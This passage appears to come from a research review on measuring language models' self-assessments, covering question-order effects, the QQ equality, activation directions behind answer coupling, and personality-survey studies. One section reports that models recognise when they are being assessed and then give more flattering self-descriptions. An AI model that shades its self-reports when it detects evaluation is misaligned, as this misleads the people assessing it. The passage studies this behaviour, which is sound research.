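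Asking for a number avoids the list, but the answer can still depend on whether the question is about right or wrong answers. A tester can ask half of the conversations what percentage of problems the model gets right and the other half what percentage it gets wrong, then subtract the second figure from 100. If the model answers 80% right and 35% wrong, the two success rates are 80% and 65%, and neither is a trustworthy baseline by itself.

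A model that answers yes to both "Are you reliable at statistics?" and "Are you unreliable at statistics?" may prefer the word "yes" or the option printed first. Reversing the question alone is not enough to separate these preferences. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them by varying the direction of the question, the printed order of the answers and the answer labels in every combination, using twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

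The largest apparent yes/no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. But in several of the newest models, which looked nearly unbiased when Huang only flipped the question, the full set of combinations revealed a strong bias toward a particular verdict. Huang also let the models answer in free text and had a separate model record their decisions. The results agreed well with ratings on a graded scale (the median correlation was 0.87), so free text may be a good alternative to a forced choice, though moral judgments and self-ratings could differ in this respect.

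### How far the rating should move

Suppose that the shift of −15 points holds up across wordings and scales. The tester can then compare it with the change that the probes would justify. A simple benchmark treats the model's baseline rating as if it summarised a number of earlier tasks. A baseline of 80% might carry as much weight as 16 successes and 4 failures, which statisticians write as a Beta(16, 4) distribution. Its mean is 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%. After new tasks with known outcomes, the tester adds the successes and failures to the two counts:

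warranted rating = (16 + new successes) / (20 + new tasks).

If the model fails five tasks drawn at random from the domain, and detects the failures, its rating should fall from 80% to 16/25, or 64%. If it solves all five, its rating should rise to 21/25, or 84%. The fall is four times as large as the rise because a failure is 80 percentage points below the expected success rate, while a success is only 20 points above it. A larger shift after failures than after successes is therefore not in itself a sign of distortion.

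The answer depends heavily on how much weight the baseline rating gets. With Beta(160, 40), which has the same mean but the weight of 200 tasks, five failures lower the rating only to 160/205, or 78%. With Beta(4, 1), they lower it to 4/10, or 40%. One way to choose the weight is to measure how far a model's ratings of different subjects usually are from its real accuracy. Beta(16, 4) has an SD of about 9 points, so it would suit a model whose ratings are typically off by about that much. The baseline should get much less weight if the model overestimates itself by 25 points on average, as Yin and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B.

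Hard probes justify a smaller fall because the tester did not draw them at random. Suppose that a fifth of university-level statistics problems are hard, and that the model expects to solve 40% of these and 90% of the rest. Its overall rating is still 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Of the 20 imagined tasks behind this rating, 4 are hard, with 1.6 successes, and 16 are ordinary, with 14.4. When the model fails five hard problems, only the hard part of the estimate changes:

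expected success on hard problems = 1.6 / (4 + 5) = 17.8%

warranted rating = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 17.8% = 75.6%.

The rating should fall by about 4 points, not 16. If the system had solved two of the five problems, as it expected to, its estimate for hard problems would have stayed at 3.6/9, or 40%, and its rating at 80%. The calculation assumes that failures on hard problems provide no evidence about performance on ordinary ones. They probably provide some, so the warranted rating would be somewhat below 75.6%.

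In the example, though, nobody marked the answers, so the model knows only how its attempts looked and cannot count them as five failures. A benchmark for this case must account for how well the model recognises its own mistakes. Suppose it doubts 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and that it doubts all five of its answers to randomly drawn problems. By Bayes' theorem, the expected number of correct answers among the five is about 2.1, so the warranted rating is (16 + 2.1) / 25, or about 72%. If the model were just as likely to doubt a right answer as a wrong one, its doubts would provide no evidence, and its rating should stay at 80%.

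| What the model has to go on | Warranted rating |
|---|---|
| Five known failures on random problems | 64.0% |
| Five doubtful answers to random problems | 72.3% |
| Five known failures on hard problems | 75.6% |
| Five doubtful answers to hard problems | 76.4% |

On hard problems it makes little difference whether the model knows that it failed, because it expected to fail most of them anyway. The last row is the one that applies to the example. It allows a fall of about 4 points, but the mean rating after hard probes was 15 points below the baseline. Even after subtracting 2 points for the length of the conversation, about 9 points remain that the evidence does not justify. (The rating of 65% is still close to the true accuracy of 70%, but only by luck.)

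Those 9 points could come from priming, from a different understanding of "university-level statistics" or from a poor sense of how hard the probes were. If the unexplained part of the shift disappears when the global question describes the pool of problems in detail, the model was probably interpreting the question differently. The tester can use the already marked answers from the accuracy test to measure how often the model doubts right and wrong answers.

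### Yes/no questions and the QQ equality

Some testers will prefer yes/no questions, such as "Are you reliable at university-level statistics?" and "Can you derive the limiting distribution of a sample median?" If each question comes first in half of the conversations, the tester can compare how often the model answers yes to each question in each position and how its two answers are related. Kang (2026) proposes two measures for this in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*.

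The order-sensitivity score adds up the two changes in the rate of yes answers, ignoring their signs. If moving a question from first to second place lowers its yes rate by 10 points, and the same move raises the other question's rate by 5, the score is 15 points. The other measure, q, compares how often the two answers differ, meaning that one is yes and the other is no:

q = P(answers differ when A comes first) − P(answers differ when B comes first).

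The QQ equality (short for "quantum question") is the condition q = 0. Under this condition, question order can affect the answers but not how often the two answers differ overall.

The standard example is the Gallup poll from September 1997 about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the results for people who answered yes or no to both questions:

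| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |

Clinton's yes rate is the sum of the first two rows. It rose 5.3 points, from 53.5% when his question came first to 58.8% when it came second. Gore's fell 9.5 points, from 76.2% when his question came first to 66.7% when it came second. The order-sensitivity score is 5.3 + 9.5 = 14.8 points. But the share of people who answered the two questions differently was 22.1% in one order (4.47 + 17.67) and 22.5% in the other (2.55 + 19.91), so q is only about −0.3 points.

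The match is closer than expected for samples of this size. The standard error of q is about 2.8 points, so a difference of 3 points would also have been consistent with the equality. The wider evidence is more convincing. According to a summary quoted in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016), the equality held across 70 national field experiments, each with 651 to 3,006 participants.

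Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. They represent a person's opinion as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow is to the direction for yes, the more likely the person is to say yes. Answering then turns the arrow to the direction of the answer given. In the simplest version, the chance that the two answers differ depends only on the angle between the two questions' yes directions. That angle is the same in either order, so the answers differ equally often in both.

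The derivation assumes that nothing except the previous question changes the context. In another Gallup poll, interviewers asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. They broke this condition by giving some background on each player just before asking about him, and q was 15 points, clearly different from zero. A tester who adds an explanation before one of the questions to a model shouldn't expect the equality to hold either.

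### Why passing the test does not identify a cause

Satisfying the QQ equality doesn't show how a model forms its answers. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) raised an early objection that ordinary probabilities satisfy the equality whenever the order of the questions makes no difference. This is true, but it doesn't explain the Clinton and Gore poll, in which the order did make a difference.

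Kang has a stronger argument, which is that simple repetition can produce large order effects and still satisfy the equality exactly. Suppose that a model says yes to the global question 80% of the time when it comes first, and yes to the specific question 40% of the time when it comes first. In half of its conversations, the model repeats its first answer regardless of what the second question is. In the other half, it answers the second question as if it had come first. The answers then differ with probability

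global question first: 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28

specific question first: 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.28.

So q is exactly zero, yet the yes rate for the global question falls from 80% to 60% when it comes second. This is not a warranted update, since the model is only repeating a word. Kang notes that this kind of repetition fits the human data badly, but it could still explain shifts in language models. An earlier yes or no can pull a model's later answer toward the same word, and Armstrong found that the strength of this effect varies between models and system prompts.

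Failing the test doesn't show whether an update is justified either. A nonzero q rules out the standard quantum model, but other quantum models and many ordinary ones can produce it. In the repetition example, the equality would fail if the AI system repeated a "no" more often than a "yes".

### Saturation

Kang tried the method on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were versions of these with different names, and five were new. None asked the model about its own abilities. Kang recorded the probability the model gave to each permitted answer instead of collecting many answers. Kang then wrote each of the two possible first answers into the conversation in turn, asked the second question and recorded the probabilities again. Multiplying each set of probabilities by the probability of that first answer gives the same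 kind of table as the Gallup poll, even for first answers the model would almost never give.

Kang mainly found that there was hardly any variation to analyse. Kang counted a pair as saturated if the model put more than 99% of the probability on one answer at more than half of the points measured, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang then told the model to answer like an average American adult in the year of the original survey. This was possible for eight pairs, seven of which were saturated. The new instructions completely changed some answers, but the model was nearly as certain of the new answers as of the old ones.

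In a survey, "60% yes" usually means that people disagree, but a saturated model can only move between almost certain yes and almost certain no, so a trivial change in the prompt can flip its answer. Swapping the answer labels had this effect. For most of the pairs, the model had to reply with "A" or "B", and Kang ran each pair with both assignments of these letters. For the Clinton and Gore questions, q was −0.56 when A stood for yes and +0.92 when B did, so the average, +0.18, is far from both values. For 4 of the 13 pairs with letters, the equality held under one assignment and failed under the other.

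Averaged over the labels, 13 of the 18 pairs violated the equality and 5 satisfied it. A pair can satisfy the equality even when question order changes the answers substantially. In one of the five, when one question came first, the model answered yes to both with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. When the other came first, it answered no to both every time. The yes rate for each question therefore changed by 39 percentage points, but q was zero because the two answers always matched in both orders.

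Kang also checked whether q was ever larger than the order-sensitivity score. That would mean the link between the two answers had changed by more than the separate yes rates could account for. The pilot did not establish this for any pair, although the result was unclear for a few.

Saturation is a problem for percentage ratings too, since models often give nearly constant self-reports. If a model answers "80%" in all 63 baseline conversations, the SD is zero and, by the sample-size formula, a few conversations would have been enough, but only for that wording. A tester who sees no variation should put more of the budget into new wordings and probes.

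A yes/no question can also hide a real effect. If hard probes lower the probability of a yes from 99.99% to 99%, the odds fall from about 10,000 to 1 to about 100 to 1, but the yes rate changes by less than 1 point, so someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the probes had no influence. Huang separately estimates how easily the framing sways a model and how decisive the model is, so that a model that always gives the same answer does not automatically count as robust. For a self-assessment, the simplest precaution is to run a small pilot with the yes/no question and switch to a graded scale if the answer almost never varies.

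## How a model's earlier answers pull its later ones

Researchers can test whether language models show the same order effects as people by giving them the same questions. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 14 of the studies from Many Labs 2, including the 1991 study of life satisfaction. They ran that study's two questions 1,040 times, half in each order. The correlation between the answers was −0.45 when the general question came first and −0.49 when the relationship question came first. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.365).

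The negative signs are odd, because both correlations are positive in people. At face value, they mean that the model tended to report a less satisfying life in runs where it reported a happier relationship. A high number may have meant satisfaction on one question and dissatisfaction on the other, in which case the true correlations would be 0.45 and 0.49. The effect size q is close to zero either way. The formula used for the human studies gives −0.06, but Park and colleagues list 0.06, which would be right if one scale was reversed.

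The rerun was a weak test because each run was a single prompt containing the whole survey, so GPT-3.5 received both questions before answering either. GPT-3.5 also has no relationship to be satisfied with, and its answers varied between runs only by chance, not because of differences in life circumstances, as people's do.

Another survey in the project gives more reason to think that earlier answers affect later ones. GPT-3.5 first placed itself on a political scale and then rated how relevant 15 considerations were to deciding whether something is right or wrong. It called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs when that option came last in the list, and strongly liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the list. The moral ratings partly followed the label. Ratings from the "liberal" runs were closer to those of human liberals than ratings from the "conservative" runs were,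 but they still resembled human conservatives' ratings more. Park and colleagues suggest that the model fitted its later answers to its earlier one. But the reversed list was still in the prompt and could have influenced the moral ratings directly. An experiment would have to change only the first answer to rule this out.

### Changing one word

Armstrong ran such an experiment on 22 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so researchers can inspect and alter what happens inside them. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

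The questions were about 120 subjects, each an activity, food, animal or social group. Each category had its own six yes/no questions. For chess, they included "Is chess a sport?", "Is chess physically demanding?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Any of the six could come first and any of the other five second, which makes 30 ordered pairs for each subject and 3,600 in total.

For each pair, Armstrong wrote the first question and a one-word answer into the conversation, as if the model had already replied, and then asked the second question. The inserted answer was "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, that word must have caused any difference in the second answer.

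Armstrong measured the difference in log-odds. If a model says yes with probability p and no otherwise, the log-odds of a yes are ln[p / (1 − p)]. They are zero when p is 50%, positive when yes is more likely and negative when no is more likely. The effect of the first answer on the second is called the coupling:

coupling = log-odds of a second yes after a first yes − log-odds of a second yes after a first no.

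Suppose a tester uses this method, first asking "Can you derive the limiting distribution of a sample median?" and then "Are you reliable at university-level statistics?" If the model answers yes to the second question with probability 80% after an inserted yes and 60% after an inserted no, the coupling is ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. The table gives this case and two others, all invented.

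| Chance of a second yes after a first yes | After a first no | Change in probability | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | +20 points | +0.98 |
| 60% | 80% | −20 points | −0.98 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | +0.09 points | +2.30 |

The last row shows a saturated answer. Its coupling is more than twice that of the first row, so log-odds can make a practically unimportant influence look large. Saturation was also common in Armstrong's tests of instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions). In about two thirds of those pairs, the model put at least 99% of the probability on one answer when it received the second question alone.

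The effect was still large enough to matter in practice. In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer changed the probability of the second answer being yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, ignoring direction. In the other model, Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points.

### A shared direction in the activations

Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong recorded the activations at the inserted answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted the "No" list from the "Yes" list. The difference gives the direction from the "No" point to the "Yes" point, which Armstrong calls the question's commitment direction.

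Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Armstrong found that the more similar two questions' arrows were, the more positive the coupling between the questions tended to be. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models and was generally higher in larger ones. Armstrong calculated this correlation on activities, foods, animals and groups that had not been used to choose the layer.

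The correlation does not seem to arise only because similar questions get similar answers. Each arrow came from a conversation containing only one question, and the correlation was still between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong accounted for the similarity of the questions' wording and of the activations just before the answer.

The arrows for different questions also have a large part in common. Armstrong averaged them to get one shared direction for each layer and could then test what happens without it. Suppose the activations measure 5 along this direction after a yes and −1 after a no, and average 2 in ordinary text. The test sets both values to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. The coupling should disappear if it depends on this direction.

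Removing the shared direction left at most 15% of the coupling in any model, and at most 17% when Armstrong grouped the pairs by how confident the model was in its second answer. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%. This is strong evidence that the shared direction is part of the cause, since removing a by-product of the effect would not weaken it.

The direction is shared across topics, so answering yes to a question about chess changes the activations in much the same way as answering yes to one about nurses. Neutral filler made up of yes/no questions might therefore shift a model's later self-rating on statistics, even if the questions have nothing to do with statistics. This is a guess, because Armstrong only paired questions about the same thing, but a tester can avoid the risk by using filler that asks for summaries.

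Removing the direction is not a practical fix for order effects, because it can damage the model. In Gemma-2-27B, it multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 15. Leaving the first token of the text untouched limited the increase to 10%. Even then, removing the direction reversed 34% of Qwen3-4B's answers to single questions and 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as the influence of its last answer.

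### Towards the first answer or away from it

A positive coupling means the first answer makes the same word more likely in the second, and a negative one means it makes that word less likely. Both were common across the 22 models, and in 15 of them fewer than half of the pairs were positive. All the pairs were positive in Qwen3-0.6B, but only 12% were in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

Some negative couplings make sense. A person who says that snakes are dangerous will probably say that a snake is not a good pet. The first answer could also be informative because the system prompt in the main experiment instructed the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. If this imaginary adult has just said that most lawyers are honest, that answer is evidence about the person the model is supposed to imitate, and a yes to "Are most lawyers trustworthy?" would be a reasonable expectation.

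However, relations between the questions cannot explain what happened when Armstrong changed the system prompt. Armstrong repeated the experiment on six of the models with a prompt that called the model a helpful assistant. The table gives the share of pairs with positive coupling.

| Model | Survey respondent | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 62% |
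| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48% | 46% |

The questions and inserted answers were the same in both columns, but the usual effect of the first answer reversed in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The role in the system prompt seems to have mattered more than the form of the questions. When Armstrong kept the survey respondent role but turned the questions into true/false statements, the share was 18%, close to the original 12%. Kang tried out the QQ equality on the same model, so the order effects in that pilot might differ under another system prompt.

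Armstrong proposes that the first answer always leaves a trace along the shared direction, but the second question determines how that trace affects the second answer. To test this, Armstrong moved the activations a fixed distance along the direction and recorded how the answer to each second question changed. In 19 of the 20 models tested this way, these changes predicted the couplings fairly well or very well, while the strength of the trace left by the first question did not. Armstrong notes that this evidence is only correlational.

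Training also affects the response. In three models tested before instruction tuning, the answers to between 0% and 21% of questions moved in the opposite direction to the push. In the tuned versions of the same models, the range was 14% to 49%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of those three, it was 96%. A tester who finds that a yes to one question raises a model's self-rating therefore cannot assume the same effect after an update or in a product with a different system prompt.

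### Testing a self-rating in the same way

None of Armstrong's questions was about the model's own abilities, and every answer was a yes or a no. An earlier "Yes" may affect a percentage less than it affects another yes/no answer. Armstrong also turned off hidden reasoning in the Qwen3 models that have it, and a model that reasons before giving a rating might depend less on its previous answer.

The inserted answers are another limitation. When a model is almost certain of its first answer, one of the two inserted words is something it would almost never have written, so the coupling measures the effect of a very unusual answer. This is useful for finding a mechanism, but it does not measure how much self-ratings would vary in ordinary conversations, where the model would nearly always give the same first answer.

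The method would be easy to adapt, though. The tester could insert "Yes" or "No" after the question about the sample median and then ask what percentage of university-level statistics problems the model solves. As a control, they could insert the same two words after "Is chess a sport?" In this invented example, the difference between the ratings after a yes and after a no has two possible patterns:

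| Question before the rating | If the word matters | If the subject matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sample median | 10 points | 10 points |
| Chess | 9 points | 1 point |

In the first pattern, the model's rating depends almost entirely on whether it said yes or no, while in the second it depends on whether it said yes or no about statistics. Neither pattern would justify a change in the rating, because the tester chose the answer, and a "No" the tester inserted is not evidence that the model cannot do the derivation. But the second pattern would at least suggest that the model could respond to real evidence on the subject.

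### Writing an essay and changing an attitude

A model usually writes far more than one word before it rates itself. In the statistics example, it writes five solutions. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiments on how a longer piece of a model's own writing affects its later judgments. These experiments are about political attitudes.

They borrowed the design from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the essay's position. According to the theory, they do so to reduce the conflict, and they should change more if they believe they chose to write it.

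In two preregistered studies by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its attitude towards him then moved in the direction of the essay. The change was much larger when the prompt gave GPT-4o the illusion of choosing which essay to write. The researchers concluded that the model has "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood", but said it is still unclear how closely its behaviour reflects the way attitudes change in people. The title of their January 2025 preprint refers to "cognitive consistency", while the title of the published article refers to cognitive dissonance, a more specific claim.

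Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disputed this claim in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times and added conversations in which the essay was part of the user's message instead of being written by GPT-4o. A user's essay should not create dissonance, since the model has done nothing that conflicts with its attitude. But the model's attitude shifted towards the essay in both kinds of conversation. This happened in the chat interface, through OpenAI's programming interface, and when a single message contained the whole exchange.

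This is good evidence that an essay can change a model's stated attitude whoever wrote it. It does not show that authorship makes no difference, because one author's essay could still produce a larger shift than the other's. The new experiments also varied only the position of the essay and its author, so they did not test why the illusion of choice mattered. Cummins and colleagues reply that language models often respond strongly to small, arbitrary changes in a prompt, and see no evidence that the prompt about choice was different. They may well be right, but an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could offer the model the choice and then insert an essay written by the user. If the attitude changed just as much, the change could not depend on the model having written what it chose.

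If a model's rating of itself is based on evidence, it should fall more after the model's own failures than after someone else's. The model's failed derivation is evidence about the model, while a student's mainly suggests that the problem is hard. Authorship should not matter much for an opinion about a politician, because an argument is equally strong whoever writes it.

A tester can check this by showing the same five failed solutions as the model's own work in some conversations and as a student's work in others. If the average rating is 65% after the model's own solutions and 66% after the student's, the model's performance explains little of the fall from 80%, which probably comes from having a page of failed statistics in the context. If the ratings are 65% and 78%, the model seems to distinguish evidence about itself from evidence about someone else. Models tend to be more confident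 in answers that appear to be their own, so they may overlook mistakes in them that they would notice in a student's. The tester could address this by marking all five solutions as wrong in both versions.

### What the question itself does

Like the answers and essays discussed so far, the request for a rating is text in the context, and it can alter the internal state that the rating is supposed to report. *Don't Ask* tested this on eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. It covered four affective concepts: wellbeing (sad or happy), interest (bored or interested), focus (distracted or focused) and impulsivity (impulsive or planning).

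They built an internal readout for each concept in much the same way as Armstrong found the commitment directions. For wellbeing, they told the model to respond as if happy or as if sad, averaged its activations for each, and took the difference, with some scaling. This gives a direction from sad to happy, and the readout measures how far along it the activations are at a given moment.

Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. At every turn, the researchers asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of how happy it was "right now", then deleted the question and answer so they could not affect later turns. They compared each rating with two readouts, one from the response just before the question and one from just after the question, as the model began its answer.

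The ratings were only weakly related to the readout taken before the question. When that readout was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the concept. For the readout taken after the question, the increase was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the readouts for these concepts fell.

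To measure how much the question moved the readout, the researchers compared the readout with its value in the model's next response to an ordinary user message. At the start of the answer to the rating question, the readout differed from that value by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, which has nothing to do with feelings, moved the readout just as far.

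The readouts shifted by different amounts in different conversations, which changed their order. A uniform shift would not have mattered much, because the happier-looking conversations would still have had the higher readouts. Between the starts of two consecutive ordinary responses, the readouts had a median correlation of 0.50. When the second response answered the rating question instead, the correlation was about 0.12. Most of the differences between conversations on this measure were therefore gone by the time the model gave its rating.

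The question format may explain part of this. All the questions asked for only a number, and the activations just before a model writes a number probably reflect the number it is about to write. The study used only one wording for each concept, so it cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of having to reply with a number.

The researchers also steered the models, which means they pushed the activations along each direction while the model answered. Switching from a push towards one end of a concept to an equal push towards the other changed the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept. The change was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. The ratings were therefore not arbitrary, and the models seem to use these activations to produce them.

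But they do not use them very selectively. The rating was more closely related to the readout for its own concept than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A wellbeing rating, for instance, might follow the readout for interest more closely than the one for wellbeing. Larger models were no more selective, although the question moved their readouts slightly less. The largest model was small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the most capable models.

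A tester can check an ability rating by marking answers, which isn't possible with a happiness rating. If a model gives 70% as its success rate on university-level statistics problems and does solve 70% of them, the rating is accurate whether or not it reflects anything that was happening inside the model before the question. The findings matter more for someone who treats the rating as a report of how confident the model already was. Even the baseline rating of 80% comes after a question, so it may be weak evidence of the model's state beforehand.

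With an open-weight model, a tester could look for when the shift arises. They would need an internal readout of confidence in statistics, recorded just before and just after the global question in each conversation. If the readout is already lower before the question in conversations with hard problems, the problems have changed the model's state. If it is the same in every arm before the question and differs only afterwards, the problems have probably changed how the model interprets or answers the question.

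## How a run of questions can reveal that the model is being assessed

Earlier questions also show a model what kind of conversation it is in. A user who asks only "Are you careful?" might just be curious. If the user has already asked whether the model finishes what it starts, makes friends easily and worries about things, the conversation looks like a personality test. A model that gives more flattering answers on tests would then describe itself more favourably, even though the earlier questions contain no evidence about how careful it is.

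This explanation works only if the model is better at recognising a questionnaire after several items than after one, and if recognising it makes the answers more favourable. Recognition here means only that the model can identify where the questions come from. The model could give favourable answers without wishing to be liked, because people often describe themselves flatteringly in personality tests and the model may have learned the pattern from them.

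### One item or twenty

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. Most people consider it desirable to score high on four of these traits and low on the fifth, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The researchers put 1 to 20 items in each prompt and started a new conversation for every batch. The models rated each item on a five-point scale.

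These are the results for GPT-4, with changes in standard deviations (SDs) of the trait among people:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five changes are in the desirable direction, and they average 1.20 SDs. A person who moved up by that much from an average score would score higher than about 88% of people. The other models shifted in the same direction. From 1 to 10 items per prompt, the average shift was 0.18 SDs in Llama 2, 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 in Llama 3 and 1.06 in GPT-4.

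Salecha and colleagues tested whether the models could identify the source of the items. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that models with better recognition also have a larger bias. The evidence for this is weak because so few models were tested, and GPT-3.5 still shifted by 0.48 SDs, not far below Claude 3 Opus.

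A more direct test was to tell GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers then became more favourable even when the prompt contained a single item, by about as much as when it was given five items at once. Neither the length of the batch nor the influence of earlier answers can explain this result.

The label may have led GPT-4 to answer as if someone were judging it, or to imitate the answers people usually give on such surveys. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same survey in two sets of conversations, describing it as anonymous research in the first and as a test for choosing an AI system in the second. If the model is responding to being judged, the second description should produce more favourable answers.

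Salecha and colleagues also did not measure an order effect in the strict sense, because they sent all the items in a batch in one message. Rearranging the items made little difference to the bias, as we would expect if the bias arises when a model recognizes the questionnaire and it can do so from almost any handful of items. To measure an order effect, a tester would have to send the items one at a time and compare answers to the same item when it comes first and when it comes tenth.

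### Agreeing with more statements

A tendency to agree could also produce flattering scores, since agreeing with statements such as "I pay attention to details" makes a model seem more conscientious. Agreeing with reverse-coded items, such as "I do not pay attention to details", lowers the score.

When Salecha and colleagues reverse-coded every item, GPT-4's scores still became more favourable in larger batches, by an average of 0.37 points (0.54 human SDs). When they worded every item positively, the shift was 0.76 points (1.15 SDs). A tendency to agree with items would, by itself, have made the reverse-coded scores less favourable, so it cannot fully explain the shift.

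It may be part of it, however. Suppose that agreement adds as much to the shift in the positive version as it takes away in the reversed one. The rest of the shift would then be the average of the two:

(0.76 + 0.37) / 2 ≈ 0.57 points,

or about three quarters of the shift in the positive version. This is only a rough estimate, because negated statements may affect a model in other ways. Salecha and colleagues found a similar bias after paraphrasing the items, so GPT-4 was probably not just repeating memorised answers to well-known sentences.

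### When earlier answers stay in the conversation

*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) found that the personality scores of ChatGPT and Llama 2 also depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the answer options. Two later studies varied the order of the questions while keeping the model's earlier answers in the conversation.

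In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented 71 personality items one at a time in 250 random orders. They used deterministic settings, so differences between runs should come almost entirely from the order. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation (SD) of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. For comparison, an item rated 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has an SD of exactly 0.3.

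This does not necessarily contradict the small effect of order in the 2024 study, which measured average scores for whole traits. If the answers to nine items vary independently with an SD of 0.3, their average has an SD of only 0.3 / √9 = 0.1. The variation would cancel less if one unusual answer shifted the next few in the same direction.

The model's recognition that it is being assessed is unlikely to have caused these order effects. The first prompt in every conversation told the model that it was taking part in "a psychological evaluation", whichever item came first. A better explanation is that earlier answers influenced later ones.

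Tosato and colleagues also found that larger models gave steadier answers and described themselves more favourably. These results may be connected, since a model that rates itself near the top of the scale has little room to vary, so its ratings can be steady and still inflated.

Reasoning before answering generally increased the variation between runs, including in Claude models from 2025, while the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models became more certain of each answer. The researchers suggest that models produce different justifications in different runs, which lead them to different ratings. The experiment's settings allowed some randomness, so not all of the extra variation came from the order of the questions.

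*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three orders of a 120-item personality questionnaire: random, grouped by trait, and alternating between traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo gave similar personality profiles in all three. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

Grouping the items might make it more obvious what the questionnaire measures, but another experiment in the same study supports a simpler explanation, that models copy their earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier answers with the neutral option, which the models had chosen only two or three times in 120 items. The two GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. The order-sensitive models were therefore also the ones that copied their earlier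 answers, and copying should have a larger effect when similar items are adjacent.

The GPT models provide better, though indirect, support for recognition. Their profiles changed more than those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B when earlier items and answers stayed in the conversation, but the order of those items hardly mattered. A model that responds to being given a questionnaire would behave like this, but so would one that uses its earlier answers as examples of how to respond, which is closer to the researchers' own explanation. The recognition account also requires the profiles to become more favourable, and a large change could be in either direction.

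Keeping the history also made most models more consistent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same score under three different orders of the answer options for 45% of items when it received the items separately, and for 91% when the history was present. Tosato and colleagues likewise found that history made models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent, though they tested only four models that large. It made smaller models less consistent. Greater consistency does not make a self-description more accurate, because a model can repeat an early exaggeration.

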